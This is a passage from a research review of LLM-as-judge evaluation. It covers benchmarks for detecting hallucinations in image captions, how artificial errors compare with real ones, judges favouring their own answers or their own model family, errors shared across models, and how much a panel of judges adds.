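- **MHALO**, by Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MHALO*, has 2,155 answers and 12 types of error, covering both perception and reasoning. About half the answers have labels from people. The rest are solutions to maths problems with inserted errors.
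- **VisionHall**, by Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, in *ZINA*, has 6,854 image descriptions from 12 models, in which 211 people marked the errors. The judge receives a detailed caption written by a person as well as the image. ZINA is the detector that the researchers trained for the task.
- **DetailVerifyBench**, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, has 1,000 images, divided equally between screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which average just over 200 words. Annotators corrected the errors with as few changes as possible, and a program compared the two versions to find the false words.

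| | Best general-purpose judge | Best specially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| MHALO | GPT-4o, 40.6% | HaloDet-4B, 53.8% |
| VisionHall | GPT-4o, 29.4% | ZINA, 45.2% |
| DetailVerifyBench, real errors | Qwen3.5-397B, 13% | – |

All the scores are F1, but each benchmark counts matches differently. MHALO accepts a marked phrase if the words it shares with the human label make up at least half of all the words in either. If the false word is "plate" and the judge marks "a plate", the overlap is one word out of two, so the match counts. VisionHall takes the type of error into account as well as the words. DetailVerifyBench scores individual words, so marking "a plate" would lower the judge's precision.

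The main results of all three benchmarks lack a human baseline, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the labels. If a model writes "black pants" when the image shows a black shirt and white pants, one person might mark "black" and another "pants". Cai and colleagues reviewed 200 of their labelled answers and approved 95% of the labels. This shows the labels are reasonable, but not that another person would mark the same words.

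HaloDet-4B's lead on MHALO also depends on the kind of answer. Cai and colleagues built its training data in much the same way as the benchmark. On 155 answers they collected from other datasets, it scored 61.3%, barely ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 60.1%. The general-purpose judges were poor at recognising answers without errors, and the best had an F1 of 29.7%. Using them to estimate how many answers contain hallucinations could give a badly wrong figure.

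The output format can lower a judge's score too. Many of these tests require the judge to copy the whole answer and insert tags around the false words. ZINA instead has one model list the false phrases, a program insert the tags, and another model review them. When Wada and colleagues trained a single model to do everything at once, its F1 was 21.9%, less than half of ZINA's. ZINA still misses many errors. The first version of *ZINA* (2025) attributes this to an overly cautious reviewing model.

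Formatting may also explain an odd result on DetailVerifyBench, which uses the copying format. In a version with inserted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 found 7% of the false words and GPT-5.4 found 61%. Poor vision probably doesn't explain such a large gap, since Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than GPT-5.2 at spotting objects in DO-Bench.

Some types of real error were much easier to find than others. Gemini 3 Pro marked 40% of the false words where the caption misread text in the image, but only 9% where the caption got a spatial relation wrong. Judges also tended to miss errors that fit the scene. One caption of a Mac screenshot listed Safari in a row of icons that didn't include it, and most judges missed the error, probably because Safari normally appears there.

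Of these studies, DetailVerifyBench tested the newest judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o was the strongest general-purpose judge on both MHALO and VisionHall. In Zou and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often on the main benchmark before the researchers applied BIRCH. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Those models may misread images less often, although visual mistakes still made up most of the sampled errors in Humanity's First Exam. That exam doesn't show whether the models would trust a false description over what they can see.

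### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

Inserting errors into correct text takes less work than finding and labelling real ones, and the tester knows exactly which words are false. For DetailVerifyBench, Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then looked for them without the image, and the researchers removed any it found, since a judge could catch those from the text alone. They repeated this process to make the remaining errors harder to detect.

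| Judge | F1, real errors | F1, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The inserted errors were still far easier to find than the real ones. The scoring could explain only a small part of this gap. It seems to average F1 over captions, and about 37% of the original captions contain no errors. If those count as zero, even a perfect judge could score only about 0.63 on the original captions. The judges did come out in a similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

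Wada and colleagues also created 20,000 descriptions with inserted errors to train ZINA. The inserted errors differ clearly from the real ones, although the researchers describe the two as broadly similar. Wrong attributes, such as colours, made up 31% of the real errors and 16% of the inserted ones. False names of people, places and other entities made up 5% of the real errors and 10% of the inserted ones.

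In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) instead got their artificial errors from people, who wrote false answers to questions about images, each with a particular kind of mistake, such as a wrong count. The writers produced 400 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian, and translating each one into the other three languages brought the total to 1,600. The researchers compared these with 18,400 answers from five models. For nearly every answer, three annotators marked the false passages and labeled the type of error.

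The annotators agreed with one another more on the human-written answers, which suggests that the mistakes were clearer. These answers were also easier for a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, which labelled each answer with a type of error or as error-free. Its label matched at least one annotator's for 66% of the human-written answers, compared with 46% to 57% for the five models' answers, depending on the model.

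A simple program that used only words and letter patterns could usually identify the answers people had written, but it could identify answers from Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 about as easily. This test compares only writing styles, so it doesn't show that people make up the same mistakes that models do.

Mickus and colleagues also compared ten judges' F1 scores on the human-written answers with their scores on each model's answers. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, about as high as those between different models' answers. They conclude that human-written errors are a viable substitute for errors that models make. The evidence supports this for ranking judges, but the ten judges ranged from 2 to 38 billion parameters. Almost any reasonable test would rank many of the larger judges above the smaller ones, which helps produce a high correlation.

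Artificial errors look much less suitable for estimating how many real errors a judge will catch. On DetailVerifyBench, GPT-5.4 found 61% of the inserted false words but only 9% of the real ones. Kwon found a similar gap between examples written for a test and notes from a real system. Testers can use artificial errors to choose between judges, but they need labelled errors from real answers to correct a published hallucination rate.

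### A written rubric or the image?

A judge that reads only text doesn't have to interpret the image, because the person who wrote the rubric has already done so. But it can check only what that person wrote down. For the park question, for example, that person might write that the photograph doesn't show the park's name and that a good answer should say so.

| Mistake in the answer | Text judge with the rubric | Judge with the image but no rubric |
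|---|---|---|
| Invents a name inscribed on the bench | Can catch it, because the rubric rules it out | Can catch it, but may misread the bench or trust the answer |
| Doesn't say that the name isn't visible | Can catch it, because the rubric requires it | May not treat it as an omission |
| Calls the green bench red | Can't catch it, because the rubric doesn't mention the colour | Can catch it |
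| Says that the park opened in 1950 | Can't catch it without outside knowledge | Can't catch it without outside knowledge |

The judge for FACTS Multimodal checks answers against a rubric, the image and common knowledge, which should cover more of these cases. However, a judge given all three may still rely mostly on the text. For example, a judge that checked news summaries against the original article became less accurate when it was also given a reference summary.

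On the same VisionHall answers, GPT-4o's F1 was 27.0% when it had the human-written caption but no image, and 29.4% when it had both. The gain may be small because the caption already contained most of the useful information or because GPT-4o made little use of the image. These captions describe nearly everything in the picture. A typical rubric is less detailed, so a text-only judge using one would probably miss more of the visible errors.

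In Wada and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o never received the image without the caption, so the results can't show which source is better on its own. A fuller test would have people label a set of real answers, then give the same judge the rubric, the image or both. Reporting the judge's results separately for errors the rubric mentions and errors it omits would show whether the image helps the judge catch the omitted ones.

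## When judges share the errors of the models they grade

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, and a judge without a reference answer passes the claim. She won it in 1911. One possible cause is *self-preference*, where a judge gives higher marks to its own answers or to those of related models. Another is a *shared error*, where the judge learned the same wrong date in training.

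A judge that shares a model's error can still be impartial. If the correct answer is 1911 but the judge and one model both have 1910, the judge would pass "1910" and fail "1911" whichever model wrote them. A test for favouritism that swaps the models' names would therefore find no problem. But the measured hallucination rate would be too low for the model that wrote 1910 and too high for a model that wrote 1911.

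### Do judges favour their own answers?

An early study, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024), found that GPT-4 significantly favoured its own output, likely because the text was familiar. Judges gave higher marks than people did to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the judge model can easily predict, whether or not the judge had written it.

A judge may also rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To separate self-preference from answer quality, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The ranks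 in this table are calculated from the published results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its difference, though it looks moderate, could hardly have been larger. This makes differences for strong and weak models hard to compare.

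Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on a subset of 200 questions. The judges were therefore responding mainly to the text itself, which includes facts as well as style. If GPT-5.6 Sol learned a wrong drug dose in training, it may write that dose and approve it, while judges that learned the right dose mark it down. The ranks would look the same as if Sol favoured its own style. Sol could also be right and the others wrong, and the physicians' review that might settle this is incomplete.

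Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a better control. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a 42% chance. Only the 23-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

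Across all the experiments, this control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Most of it came from judges failing to recognise bad answers, whoever wrote them. The results were similar when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so shared errors probably don't explain the remaining self-preference. On questions about truthfulness, three small models still favoured their own answers by 9 to 12 points, but other language models had decided which answers were better. The judges were also much older models than those in Ansari and colleagues' study.

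Models from the same family can favour one another's answers too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. The table shows the share of comparisons won, counting a tie as half.

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Family's answers, judged by the same family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Other families' answers, same judge | 46.0% | 50.1% |
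| Family's answers, judged by other families | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The other judges also favored Qwen's answers and disfavored Yi's, so comparing the first two rows makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. Comparing the first and third rows removes this difference in quality and gives both families the same advantage of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect, but adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced it by 61%. This fits Wataoka and Takahashi's explanation.

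Detailed marking criteria may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of responses to computer break-ins, three judges marked specific checkpoints, and none noticeably favoured models from its own family. A human expert's scores were within one point of the judges' on 98% of checkpoints. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that judges favour their own family even when the criteria are fully objective.

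### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error.

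Shared errors can make a weak model look almost as good as a strong one. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. Model A gets 70 right and misses all 20 that the judge missed. Model B gets 90 right, and its ten errors are all among those 20. If each model gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both missed, the judge passes 82 of A's answers (70 + 12) and 86 of B's (80 + 6). The true gap of 20 points shrinks to four. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

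Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

| Each model accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
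| 20% of false claims | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The correlations in this example, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. In this example, a modest gain in accuracy helps more than choosing models from different families. Their data also showed little benefit from mixing families. With one type of classifier, both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

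Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their verdicts are as consistent as those of two models that accept only the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't distinguish these last two cases.

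### What a panel adds

Many testers use several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far errors overlapped in a panel of nine judges from seven families, using a formula from survey statistics. If *n* verdicts have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. An average of *m* independent verdicts has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

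*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli calculates *r* from the judges' errors rather than their verdicts. Each judge gets a 1 for every item it labels incorrectly and a 0 for the rest, and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' lists. Nine judges equal exactly two effective votes when *r* is (9/2 − 1) / 8, or about 0.44, which is the value Kohli found on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. On the main dataset, MNLI, *r* was 0.39. At that value, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

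| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence support or contradict another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The first two tasks resemble a grounding check. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without labelled answers. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than the average judge. Many MNLI items are also ambiguous. The correct label is the majority choice of 100 people, but at least 80 of them agreed on fewer than a fifth of the items. However, the result was similar on RewardBench, which has definite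 answers.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. By these figures, about 250 of the panel's 280 errors were on items where at least one judge dissented. People who reviewed only those items would catch about 90% of the errors, but they would have to read two-thirds of the dataset and would still miss the 29 unanimous errors.

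Judges from different companies still shared errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, and a panel with one judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Models can also share errors on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority answer was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

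Other panels have done better. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product listings, used 21 combinations of judge models and prompts. Although these amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, the panel was more accurate than any of its members. The number of effective votes therefore measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but doesn't predict whether a panel will beat its best judge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can be a good sign of a correct answer. On 198 science questions, it found only four genuine cases where the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer, which no vote could reveal. Each was caused by a shared convention or assumption.

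### Agreement based on appearance

Judges can also make the same mistake because they reward the same surface features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investor pitch from a Chinese tutoring company that projected rapid growth. Claude 4.5 Opus scored it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.9, and both praised its professional tone and formatting. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of for-profit tutoring.

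Their remedy, MERG, has four steps:

1. The judge writes down what it knows about the subject, before it reads the answer.
2. It lists features that could mislead it, such as a confident tone.
3. It turns this knowledge into a rubric for the task.
4. It scores the answer and cites evidence from the text.

With MERG, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. In the main experiment, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Agreement rose on education and academic writing, where professional standards are clearer, and fell slightly on literature.

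Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was superficial. The tutoring example supports this, but the fall in agreement is weaker evidence because the judges were now using different rubrics. In a separate comparison, judges that wrote their own rubrics had average correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 on the two models' answers. When the judges had to use the same five headings, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. The study had no human scores, so it can't show which method was more accurate.

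MERG should help most when a judge has learned a relevant fact but doesn't use it. It can't correct an error the judge shares with the model it grades, because a judge that learned the wrong date for Curie's prize would put that date in its rubric. Giving the judge a human-checked rubric or the source itself could correct the error.

### When one judge is enough

Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking on FACTS Parametric as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so they kept the single judge for simplicity.

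This is reassuring for short answers with a reliable reference. For example, the reference answer for the musician Kevin Abstract's home town is Corpus Christi, Texas. The judge only has to compare two place names, so it can grade the answer correctly even if it learned a different town in training. Such a short answer also leaves little room for style to affect the verdict. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied a third of the panel's grades and all the judges used the same references.

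The result is much less informative about long answers. If a rubric doesn't cover a false claim, as can happen in FACTS Multimodal, the judges could all accept the claim. Song and colleagues' three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between their scores for individual answers was only 0.72. Even agreement on every answer wouldn't show that the judges were right. To check, people would need to label a random sample of answers, including those on which all the judges agreed.
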